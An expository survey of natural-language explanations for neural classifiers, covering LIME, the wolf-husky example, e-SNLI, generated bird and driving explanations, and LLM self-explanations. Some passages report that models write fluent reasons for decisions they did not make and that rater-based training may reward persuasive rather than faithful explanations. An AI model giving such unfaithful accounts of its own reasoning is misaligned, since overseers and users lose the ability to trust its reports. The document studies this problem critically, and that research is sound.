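# Natural-language explanations of neural classifiers, and reasons that are non-intuitive or unclear

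## Classifiers, reasons and explanations in words

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as an image, a text or a loan application, to one of a set of categories. A natural-language explanation of a classifier is a rule, phrase or sentence offered as the reason for its decision. *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2020) argues that words suit this purpose because people of different backgrounds can interpret them without learning the mathematics. But an explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong about the network. It can also be right but baffling, because the network relied on something that no person would have thought relevant. Some explanations are too vague for anyone to say what would make them false.

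Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate these problems in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked the 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "Husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They wanted to see whether people would notice. Because they planted the flaw themselves, we know fairly well what a correct explanation would be, which is rarely true of real classifiers.

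### From pixels to probabilities

The wolf classifier takes its first stage from Inception, an image network built at Google and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). Inception's input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its own weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The output is a grid of 56 by 56 points with 64 numbers at each point, or 200,704 numbers in all. These numbers are the layer's activations for that picture.

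The full network has 22 layers with weights. The grid shrinks as the computation goes on, while the list of numbers at each point grows, until a final averaging step leaves one list of 1,024 numbers. The last layer turns that list into 1,000 scores, one for each category (Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are two separate ones). A function called softmax converts the scores *s* into probabilities that add up to one:

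*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The category with the highest probability is the decision.

Ribeiro and colleagues left this computation early. They took the activations after the first pooling layer and trained a logistic regression on them, which is about the simplest classifier there is for two categories. It multiplies every activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

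P(wolf) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

With the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, *w* has 200,704 entries, far too many for 20 photographs to determine. A vast number of weight settings will sort the 20 photographs correctly, and nothing in the photographs favours settings that depend on the animal over settings that depend on the ground. The choice of layer probably made this problem worse. Tjoa and Guan (2019) note in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that shallow layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as lines and curves. A pale strip along the bottom of a photograph is easier to build from these patterns than the shape of a muzzle.

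### Why the weights do not read as reasons

Everything the classifier does follows from its weights and the input, so in principle one could explain it by printing the weights. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, call this arguably the least abstract explanation possible. It would be complete, but nobody could use it. Inception has about 6.8 million weights, based on the sum of its published layer table. Far fewer would still be too many, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, who argue that users can't be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

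Size is only one reason neural networks are hard to explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. No programmer can say what a given weight is for. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them across neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still lists both among the field's fundamental challenges.

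Sharkey and colleagues describe several neural networks that rely on cues or methods people wouldn't expect. Image models rely more on an elephant's skin texture than on its outline, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) used a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. So even if a network's weights could be translated perfectly into words, the, resulting reason might still make no sense to people, which is a different problem from being unable to read the network at all.

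Any usable explanation therefore has to leave out most of the computation. According to Madsen and colleagues, more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand, but they may reflect the model's behavior less closely. People can also choose badly what to leave out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states that a key challenge is distinguishing an account of the internal computation from a story that people have imposed on it.

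### Rules, phrases and sentences

The oldest way to put a network's reasons into words is the if-then rule, which researchers were extracting from trained networks by 1995. For the wolf classifier, a rule might be "if the lower part of the picture is light, then Wolf, otherwise Husky." The great advantage of a rule is that it is itself a small classifier, so anyone can apply it to new pictures and count how often it agrees with the network. The drawback is that rules get long. Tjoa and Guan report research in which the length of the text and the number of separate clauses caused most of the difficulty people had with sets of rules, while repeated variables caused little.

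Another option is to quote the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews with star ratings. The output was a number rather than a category, but the method also applies to classification. The generator marks each word of a review as kept or dropped, and the encoder predicts the rating from the kept words alone. Training minimises the squared error of the rating plus penalties on the number of kept words and the number of switches between keeping and dropping, which favours short selections made of unbroken phrases. The generator is given no examples of good reasons. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the target would be a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Between 80% and 96% of the selected words fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about the right aspect of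 the beer, against 65% to 88% for a network that selected words by attention weights. Those percentages measure only agreement with annotators. The design ties the selected words to the prediction, because the encoder receives no other words from the review. It remains unclear how the encoder uses those words and why the generator selects them.

The most flexible form of explanation is a newly composed sentence, which can use ideas that appear nowhere in the input. Mariotti and colleagues distinguish texts that fill in a template from texts that a network writes from scratch after training on human examples. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a film review that a classifier marks as positive. An extracted phrase can only repeat words from the review, while a composed sentence can offer the generalisation that unpredictable comedies are funny. However, the classifier may not have used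 that generalisation.

Tjoa and Guan grouped rules, extracted phrases and related methods under the heading "verbal interpretability". They warned that texts appear to provide explanations, but the mechanism that generates them may itself be unexplained. If that mechanism is another neural network, the reader must rely on a second black box to understand the first. Their overview table shows that, among the verbal methods, only the work on sets of rules included a study of human readers. For the others, the claim that people would understand the output was based on its being in words.

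### Three reasons for one wolf

One of the pictures that Ribeiro and colleagues used shows a husky on snow, and the classifier labels it "Wolf". Suppose three people each write down a reason for that decision:

- "Wolf, because the animal has a long muzzle and a lean body."
- "Wolf, because the lower part of the picture is snow or some other light surface."
- "Wolf, because the overall look of the image is characteristic of this category."

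The muzzle text is the explanation most people would expect, but it is false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. The muzzle text is plausible but not faithful, a combination they suggest may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing reason, and mistakes that reason for the model's own.

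They also argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful is no use, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but every highlight would misdescribe the model.

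The snow explanation is faithful, or nearly so. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation and will deviate from the model on some inputs. If the text had mentioned only snow, a photo of a husky on pale sand might have shown a mismatch between the explanation and the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the cue as snow or a light background, and the wording above keeps both possibilities.

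One way to compare such explanations is by simulatability, which is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the classifier's output. The reader sees the input and the explanation, but not the model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their participants ten test pictures. The classifier got two wrong, the husky on snow and a wolf without snow, and the other eight right. A reader who can tell the two animals apart and takes each explanation literally would make the following guesses.

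| Reader believes | Husky on snow | Wolf without snow | Other eight pictures | Guesses that match the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle text | Husky | Wolf | the true animal | 8 of 10 |
| Snow text | Wolf | Husky | the true animal | 10 of 10 |
| Overall-look text | no basis for a guess | no basis for a guess | no basis for a guess | none that the text supports |

A completely false reason still predicts the output on 80% of the pictures, because in most of them the animal and the ground suggest the same answer. Only the two odd pictures distinguish the muzzle text from the snow text, so the two would have tied on ordinary photographs alone. Madsen and colleagues group plausibility and simulatability together as measures of whether an explanation is useful to humans, but here the muzzle text is the more convincing of the two even though it is the worse guide to the output.

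The participants in the experiment, 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning, saw highlighted patches of the photographs and no sentences. Before seeing the highlights, 12 of them mentioned snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier to work in the real world. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow or the background and 3 trusted the classifier. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can understand a surprising reason if they know how a skewed set of training pictures produces one.

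Other reasons are non-intuitive, meaning that people can read them but cannot make sense of their connection with the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues also give an example of this, from a support vector machine rather than a neural network. It sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages, and its reasons for one decision included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This claim is clear and, as far as anyone can tell, true, but it looks like nonsense until one learns that "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages and that 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The same classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages from elsewhere.

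In both of these cases the strange reason signaled a defect, but a non-intuitive reason need not signal one. Sharkey and colleagues point to networks that predict the structure of proteins, which people cannot do at all. They infer that a system that outperforms human tools in a science must represent something about the world that people don't yet know. A true account of such a network might sound as strange as "Posting" and still be worth learning from.

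The overall-look text is instead an unclear explanation, one so vague, ambiguous or overloaded that readers cannot tell what it claims about the classifier. No photograph could be evidence against it. "Because of the background" would be clearer, but "background" could still mean snow, trees or the brightness of the sky, and each leads to different guesses about how the classifier will label the next picture. Too much detail can also make an explanation unclear, as in a rule with forty clauses.

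Any explanation text raises three questions: is it true of the classifier, does the reason make sense to people, and is the claim clear? The muzzle text is clear and makes sense, but it is false. The snow text is true and clear, but whether it makes sense depends on the reader. The overall-look text makes no definite claim, so its truth can't be tested. In practice, clarity therefore has to be checked first. Readers can settle whether a reason makes sense and whether its wording is clear, but checking its truth requires testing the classifier, for example by running it on a picture of a husky on snow and seeing what label it gives.

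## Explanation texts learned from human examples and prompted from language models

A classifier outputs a category, so explaining that output in a sentence requires a text generator. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers mostly used networks trained on sentences written by people. Today the generator is usually a large language model that also does the classifying, and the user prompts it for an explanation. Both methods derive their wording from human text, which affects the reasons they are likely to produce.

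### Justifying a bird's species

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five sentences describing the bird. They wanted explanations that mention both features visible in the photograph and features that set the species apart. For example, a western grebe and a Laysan albatross may both be large birds with white necks and black backs, but the grebe's red eye distinguishes it from the albatross.

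A bird classifier with 84% accuracy turns a photograph into 8,192 numbers, the activations just before its output layer, and predicts a species. Two stacked LSTMs then write a sentence explaining the prediction. (An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items.) At each step, the lower LSTM receives the previous word and passes its output to the upper one, which also receives the 8,192 numbers and a vector representing the predicted species. The upper LSTM outputs a probability for every possible next word. The system draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it back to the lower LSTM, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker.

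Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₀…*w*ₜ, *I*, *C*) − *λ* · E[*R*(*w̃*)], where *R*(*w̃*) = *p*(*C* | *w̃*)

The double sum runs over the *N* human sentences in a training batch and the words *w* in each. It is small when the generator gives high probability to the words that people actually wrote about image *I* of species *C*. (The paper omits the minus sign here, which must be a slip, since it describes the whole expression as something to minimise.) The other part rewards specific sentences. The generator produces a sentence *w̃*, and a separate network, trained to predict the species from a sentence alone, classifies it. The reward *R* is the probability that this network gives to the correct species, and *λ* sets the reward's weight.

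Drawing words at random is not differentiable, so the gradient of the reward can't be computed in the usual way. Hendricks and colleagues instead used a reinforcement learning technique that multiplies the gradient of log *p*(*w̃*) by the reward, which makes sentences with high rewards more probable.

The species-guessing network is a weak way to evaluate sentences. It identified the species from only 22% of human sentences it had not seen before, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. It did so for 59% of the full system's sentences, but that system had been trained to write sentences the network would classify correctly, and Hendricks and colleagues call this an unfair measure. They also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank the sentences of five systems on 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3.11 for a generator that received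 only the image. The lead is modest, given that the average over all five systems must be 3.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection", which explains how the classifier works, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", from "justification", which tells the user how visible evidence fits the output. They designed their system to produce justifications because these may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. By their own account, a good sentence from the system need not reflect how the classifier reached its output.

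### Attributes that are not in the picture

The sentences can also describe the bird incorrectly. The generator receives the species along with the image, and if most training sentences about a species mention a red spot on the head, the species alone makes "red spot" a likely output. The network that computes the reward doesn't receive the photograph, so a phrase typical of the species also raises the reward whether or not it fits this particular bird.

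Hendricks and colleagues showed how strongly the label affects the explanation by supplying wrong labels. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow and the correct label, the system described a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. Given the same photograph and the label "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head. A comparison system that received only the label did worse still, describing every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one that had none.

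Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a checking stage, which they call a phrase-critic. The 2016 generator writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph. A simple grammar rule cuts each into phrases such as "red beak", and a separate model, trained on other pictures, finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase. The critic takes the phrases, regions and matching scores and computes one score *S* for the whole sentence. To train it, the researchers altered correct sentences so that, for example, "yellow belly" became "yellow beak", and minimised

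max(0, *S*(altered) − *S*(correct) + 1)

This loss is zero when the correct sentence outscores the altered one by at least 1. In use, the system removes clumsy candidates by discarding any whose probability under the generator is too low, then keeps the highest-scoring sentence that remains.

Crowd workers then checked sentences for 2,000 test photographs. With the critic, every phrase was right in about 62% of sentences, compared with 52% without it (the paper's running text gives 60% and 51%). The share of correct individual phrases rose only slightly, from 76.6% to 78.0%. One mistaken sentence gave a red beak to a black-beaked bird that was holding red fruit.

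The critic compares the sentence with the photograph and never with the classifier. Applied to the husky on snow from the previous section, it would accept "because the animal has a long muzzle", since the husky has one. The 2018 system also writes sentences about why a bird is *not* some other species, for example that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. Hendricks and colleagues call these sentences counterfactual, but the system finds them by looking for the worst-matching phrase, without rerunning the classifier on an auklet given a long flat bill.

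### Tying the text to the controller's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to link the text of explanations to the decision itself. Their network takes dashboard video and outputs two numbers, the car's acceleration and its change of course, rather than categories, but one could use the same method with a classifier.

The controller divides each frame into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and computes a feature vector *x* for each. It then gives every region an attention weight *a*, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on only the weighted sum:

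*y* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

A region with a weight of zero contributes nothing to *y*, so it cannot affect what the car does at that moment. The weights can therefore be used to link the generated text to regions that can affect the car. Kim and colleagues built three versions of the text generator, all of which receive the controller's two outputs.

In the version with strong alignment, the generator works from the controller's own vectors *y*, and so from exactly the same weighted view of the road. With weak alignment, the generator computes its own attention weights *b*, and training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's:

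penalty = *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *a*ₜᵢ (log *a*ₜᵢ − log *b*ₜᵢ)

The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights are equal and largest where the controller gives a region a lot of weight and the generator gives it hardly any. The third version has its own attention weights and no penalty. Kim and colleagues call its output rationalisation, meaning text that justifies behaviour after the fact. They call the output of the aligned versions introspective explanation, because it draws on the system's internal state. They think a rationalisation may help passengers accept the car but is less useful for predicting what the car will do next.

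In one clip, the controller put weight on the vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators produced the explanation "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalising generator put no weight on that vehicle, and its explanation was that the car was turning right.

The difference shrinks over many clips. Three judges rated explanations for each of 250 clips, and a majority accepted 66.0% from the weakly aligned version, 64.0% from the rationalising version and 62.4% from the strongly aligned one. Weak alignment beat rationalisation by only five clips, and the version most closely linked to the controller came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something *could* matter, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that this confuses the generator. If so, the judges marked down some texts partly because the controller's attention was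 not where a person's would be. The ratings measure whether a text suits the scene, not whether it suits the controller.

The training sentences have a similar limitation. Crowd workers watched 77 hours of video from cars with human drivers, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote what the driver was doing and why, so their explanations are an observer's guesses about another person. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can obtain human explanations of what the controller was doing. Alignment changes which parts of the image the generator uses to write explanations, but the generator still learns from people what counts as a reason.

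A region can also have a high attention weight without affecting the output, as Kim and colleagues note. They add that an earlier filtering method, which they did not apply here, removed about 60% of the high-attention pixels as having no causal effect. Attention maps that concentrate on few regions are easier to read and generally accompanied better texts, but they reduced driving accuracy. The average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s² at the setting used for the human ratings, and to 5.02 m/s² at the most concentrated setting.

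### One pair of sentences, two orders

In text classification, the standard collection of human explanations comes from Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*. The task is to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One pair runs:

- Premise: a grown-up in black clothes has a stick in one hand.
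- Hypothesis: a grown-up is leaving and carries nothing.

Over 6,000 crowd workers wrote explanations for the labels in an existing set of 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. For one pair labeled contradiction, the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Workers first had to highlight the words that mattered and then use at least half of them in a sentence. Many still wrote "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair without explaining why it is neutral. Camburu and colleagues filtered out such templates and had about 11% of the explanations rewritten. In a manual check, the final error rate was just under 10%.

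They then trained networks to work in two different orders. In predict-then-explain, one encoder turns both sentences into vectors. A classifier reads the vectors and chooses a label. A text generator reads the same vectors and writes an explanation, which starts from the label as its first word. The two parts train together on

loss = *α* · loss(label) + (1 − *α*) · loss(explanation)

with *α* = 0.6. In explain-then-predict, one network reads the pair and writes an explanation, and a second network reads only this explanation and chooses the label. The second network never receives the premise or the hypothesis. This works for e-SNLI because the human explanations nearly always give the label away: a network that read only those explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time. Camburu and colleagues warn that it would not work everywhere. "A woman is a person" could explain why "a woman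 is in the park" implies that a person is in the park, or why it contradicts the claim that nobody is there.

To judge the texts, the researchers marked explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, with part marks for incomplete ones.

| Network | Correct labels | Explanations marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, no explanation | 84.01% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
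| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Generating the explanation before the label lowers accuracy by about two points but produces better texts. The order may not be the only reason the texts are better, because Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain network's settings for label accuracy and the other two networks' settings for text quality. The largest network in the comparison of texts also had an attention mechanism, which accounts for much of its lead.

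"Correct" in this table means that the text is a good argument for the right label. For predict-then-explain, the researchers counted only the 80 pairs that the network had labelled correctly, reasoning that a wrong label could not have a correct explanation. That makes sense for measuring argument quality, but it would be wrong for measuring faithfulness, because a wrong decision also has a cause, and users often want to know it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and that any evaluation that relies on correct labels brings in human ideas of what the model *should* do.

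### One string of text, and then a prompt

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, used no separate generator. They started from T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. To classify a film review, T5 takes "sentiment:" followed by the review and writes a label such as "negative". To get an explanation as well, they put the word "explain" in front of the input and added the explanation after the label in the target. For a review that complains about the acting, the target becomes "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Nothing else changes, including the loss, which is still based on the probability of each correct word given the words before it.

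This reduced the need for human-written explanations. Narang and colleagues could mix many examples that had only labels with a few that also had explanations, and the model learned to explain its answers for kinds of text on which it had seen no explanations. They defend the approach by comparing the model to people, who also explain their judgements without being able to observe their own decision-making. However, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on psychology to describe people's explanations as stories, composed afterwards, that plausibly justify what they did, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

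Current practice keeps the single string but drops the special training, because a large language model can already write fluent reasons when prompted. The result is called a self-explanation, since the same model generates both the decision and the reasons for it. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) uses a typical prompt for a yes/no classification task, deciding whether two database records match. The prompt describes the kinds of explanation wanted, then specifies a structured reply containing the yes or no and a table that scores how much each part of the records contributed. The paper compares three forms of this prompt: instructions alone, instructions with worked examples, and instructions to write out intermediate steps before the answer, known as chain-of-thought. The model generates the scores in the same way as the rest of its reply, and no separate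 procedure computes them, although they look like measurements.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had models predict a label first and then explain it in a set number of steps, the reverse of the order in chain-of-thought. They wanted examples for teaching models through prompts, so when a model chose the wrong label, they asked it to explain the right one instead. It did this without difficulty. A model can evidently write a reason for a decision it did not make, so a fluent self-explanation is not evidence that it describes how the model reached its decision.

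The order does matter for what can cause what. When the label comes first, the system in effect computes

*p*(label | input) · *p*(text | input, label)

and the label is final before the first word of the explanation exists. This guarantees that asking for an explanation did not change that decision. It also means that the text played no part in it. The text could still be an accurate report, since the activations that produced the label remain available while the model writes. But training pushes the model to write what usually follows such a label, and nothing forces it to use those activations.

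When the explanation comes first, the formula becomes

*p*(text | input) · *p*(label | input, text)

When the explanation comes before the label, it can influence the label, and asking for it may change the decision. But the model still has the input, so it may take the label directly from there without using the explanation. It may also have nearly settled on a label before it starts writing. Only the strict version of Camburu and colleagues, in which the second network receives only the text, guarantees that the label is computed from the explanation. The lower accuracy in e-SNLI suggests one reason why people rarely prompt language models this way.

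Self-explanations carry some information. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that self-explanations written in either order helped people predict a model's answers to altered questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help more than those from another model.

### What imitation rewards

All the trained systems above share one part of their loss. For a human explanation with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, they minimise

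−Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | earlier words, input, label)

with small variations. The formula refers to the human's words, the input and the label. It does not refer to what caused the label.

Suppose people look at the wolf classifier's training photographs and write why each animal is a wolf or a husky. They will write about muzzles and coats, since nobody thinks snow makes an animal a wolf. Now suppose a text generator has written "Wolf, because of the" and gives "muzzle" a probability of 0.9 and "snow" 0.1. If the human wrote "muzzle", the loss for that word is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the probabilities were reversed, the loss would be 2.30, even though snow is the classifier's actual reason. Training would therefore change the generator until it stopped mentioning snow.

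Two classifiers can give the same label to every training photograph, one because of the animal and the other because of the snow. The human-written explanations are the same for both, so a generator that receives only the photograph and the label has identical training data and will learn to write the same explanations. These will be wrong for at least one of the classifiers. If the generator also receives the classifier's activations, its inputs differ between the two cases, but the target sentences are still the same, so it minimizes its loss by ignoring the difference.

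The e-SNLI data contain a real counterpart to the snow. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise, and a network that reads only the hypothesis can get about two thirds of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues also tried to generate explanations from the hypothesis alone, and fewer than 7 of the first 100 were correct. They see this as good news, because a correct explanation is about ten times harder to produce from such shortcuts than a correct label. But if a classifier does use the shortcut, the true explanation would be "because the hypothesis contains the word *sleeping*". Training would treat this text as a mistake, because the crowd workers had to explain how the two sentences relate.

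Jacovi and Goldberg say that when text generators learn from human explanations, plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed. They add that better annotators would not help, because people cannot write faithful explanations for training, just as they cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful.

The argument shows that an explanation's resemblance to human reasons is not evidence that it is true, but it doesn't show that such explanations are usually false. When a classifier relies on the same evidence as people do, imitating people gives the right answer. Errors will lean toward intuitive reasons, because human examples lack non-intuitive ones. These systems are therefore least likely to produce non-intuitive reasons, however often those are the real ones.

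Models that imitate human explanations also copy their lack of clarity. In another set of explanations used by Narang and colleagues, the human reason why "printer" answers "What do you fill with ink to print?" is "health complications". Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, observe that if human explanations for a task differ greatly, one can't expect a model that learns from them to do better.

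Prompted language models have no training set of explanations for the task, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the argument to them. Their training on human writing favours human-like answers. In a later stage of training, human raters reward responses that seem good to them. A rater who sees only the response cannot check whether a convincing reason was the real one. This later stage is arguably the greater worry, because it selects directly for persuasive responses.

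### Attempts to supply the missing link

In the predict-then-explain network, the label and explanation losses adjust the same encoder, and WT5 uses one set of weights for both tasks. The results of Camburu and colleagues on unfamiliar text make it doubtful that, because of this sharing, features used for the explanation also serve the decision. They ran their network without further training on a collection with more varied genres. It labelled 57% of the pairs correctly, well above the one third expected from guessing. Among the correctly labelled pairs they inspected, under 2% of the explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. The shared encoder's features were still good enough to produce correct labels, but the text generator failed to express them.

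A generated explanation does not necessarily report why the network chose its label. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they pose for a picture. The network wrongly answered "neutral", and its explanation mentioned the street but not the camera. Camburu and colleagues conclude that the network chose "neutral" because it left out the information about the camera. They may be right, but the network chose the label before it generated the explanation, and the text generator could have omitted the camera for an unrelated reason.

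Attention alignment is a stronger reply because it makes the text generator use the controller's own computation. It identifies the image region the evidence came from, but not what in that region the controller responded to. If the controller attends to a region containing both a traffic light and a van's brake lights, an aligned generator can still produce "because the light is red" when the controller was responding to the van. Training will favour whichever of these causes human observers mention more often.

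When one network writes the explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation without seeing the input, the label does depend on the text, but not necessarily on its meaning. In e-SNLI, "just because … doesn't mean" is a typical phrase for neutral pairs, while "implies" is common for entailment. Although Camburu and colleagues removed the worst templates, their network still produced sentences that begin "Just because". The second network could predict the label from this phrasing alone, regardless of the argument. The setup also doesn't explain why the first network wrote that text.

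Another approach restricts the explanation generator's inputs. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) used a system that answers questions about images, with an explanation module that receives the question, the answer and features from the answering module. The explanation module can produce a plausible reason from the question and answer alone, so Ambsdorf removed those inputs to make it rely on the features. His measure of faithfulness improved only for the language part of one of two datasets.

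More recent work changes the training target to include what caused the model's decision, which imitation of human explanations leaves out. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that existing training methods often align explanations with outside reference answers, and instead rewards explanations that mention the factors that influenced the model's decision and omit the rest. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs example explanations from words that influence the model's prediction. Both approaches are limited by the accuracy of the method used to identify the influential factors.

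## Explanation texts built from measurements of the classifier

Some systems measure what caused a classifier's decision before explaining it in words. They estimate how much each part of the input or network influenced the decision, select which estimates to mention, and then write the text. Systems that imitate human explanations, by contrast, learn what people would write about a decision without learning what caused it. Measurement-based systems leave a record at every stage, so one can check the numbers against the classifier and the text against the numbers. But errors can enter at every stage, and readers will miss most of them if the text is fluent.

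### How LIME estimates influence

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to highlight patches in the wolf photographs. Its output is a feature attribution, a set of numbers measuring how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a much simpler model to the results, so it doesn't need the classifier's weights.

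For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME greys out a random selection of patches, runs the classifier *f* on the altered photograph *z*, and records the probability *f*(*z*) of the category it is explaining. A list *z*′ of ones and zeros states which patches are still visible. After a few thousand rounds, LIME fits a linear model

*g*(*z*′) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *z*′ᵢ

by choosing the weights *w* that minimise

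Σ exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. *D* is the distance between a copy and the original photograph *x*. The exponential makes copies close to the original count for more, and *σ* sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. LIME also limits how many weights can differ from zero, to keep the explanation short. A patch raises the probability of the category if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. For text, the parts are words, and LIME deletes them instead of greying them out.

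The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only near this one input, and only as well as a weighted sum can. Suppose a husky picture has two patches of snow, and either one is enough for the classifier to give "Wolf" a probability of 1. If both are greyed out, the probability is 0. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting weights are 2/3 for each patch. The linear model then predicts an impossible probability of 4/3 for the original picture, and a text based on it would say that both patches contributed, without mentioning that either alone was enough.

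Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible and hidden patches can explain why. The researchers suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result, which would at least warn them when the fit is poor.

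### A refused loan

In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) used natural language generation (NLG) to turn LIME's numbers into text explaining credit decisions. Their classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers and 73.7% accuracy, trained on an old public dataset of German credit applications. They picked an applicant whom the network refused despite a positive label in the dataset, because people are most likely to want an explanation when they think a refusal is wrong.

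LIME gave each of the applicant's nine variables a weight, and negative weights count towards refusal. The last column shows the absolute value of each weight divided by the sum of all nine absolute values, which is 1.033.

| Variable | Value | LIME weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | in debit | −0.409 | 39.6% |
| Assets | none known | −0.164 | 15.9% |
| Savings account | less than 100 | −0.152 | 14.7% |
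| Housing | free | +0.089 | 8.6% |
| Duration | 24 | −0.077 | 7.5% |
| Credit history | delayed payments | +0.061 | 5.9% |
| Other credit | none | +0.040 | 3.8% |
| Credit value | 4870 | −0.034 | 3.3% |
| Purpose | car (new) | +0.008 | 0.7% |

A program then filled in sentence templates, from the largest weight to the smallest. The text gives the variables' total influence as "81.0% to refuse credit, versus 19.0% to give credit", and attributes 40% of the decision to the current account being in debit. Forrest and colleagues don't print the calculation, but dividing by the total size of the weights, 1.033, gives the same percentages to the nearest whole number. The five negative weights add up to 0.836 in size, or about 81% of the total, and the four positive ones add up to 0.197, or about 19%. The current account's weight is 0.409 in size, or about 40%.

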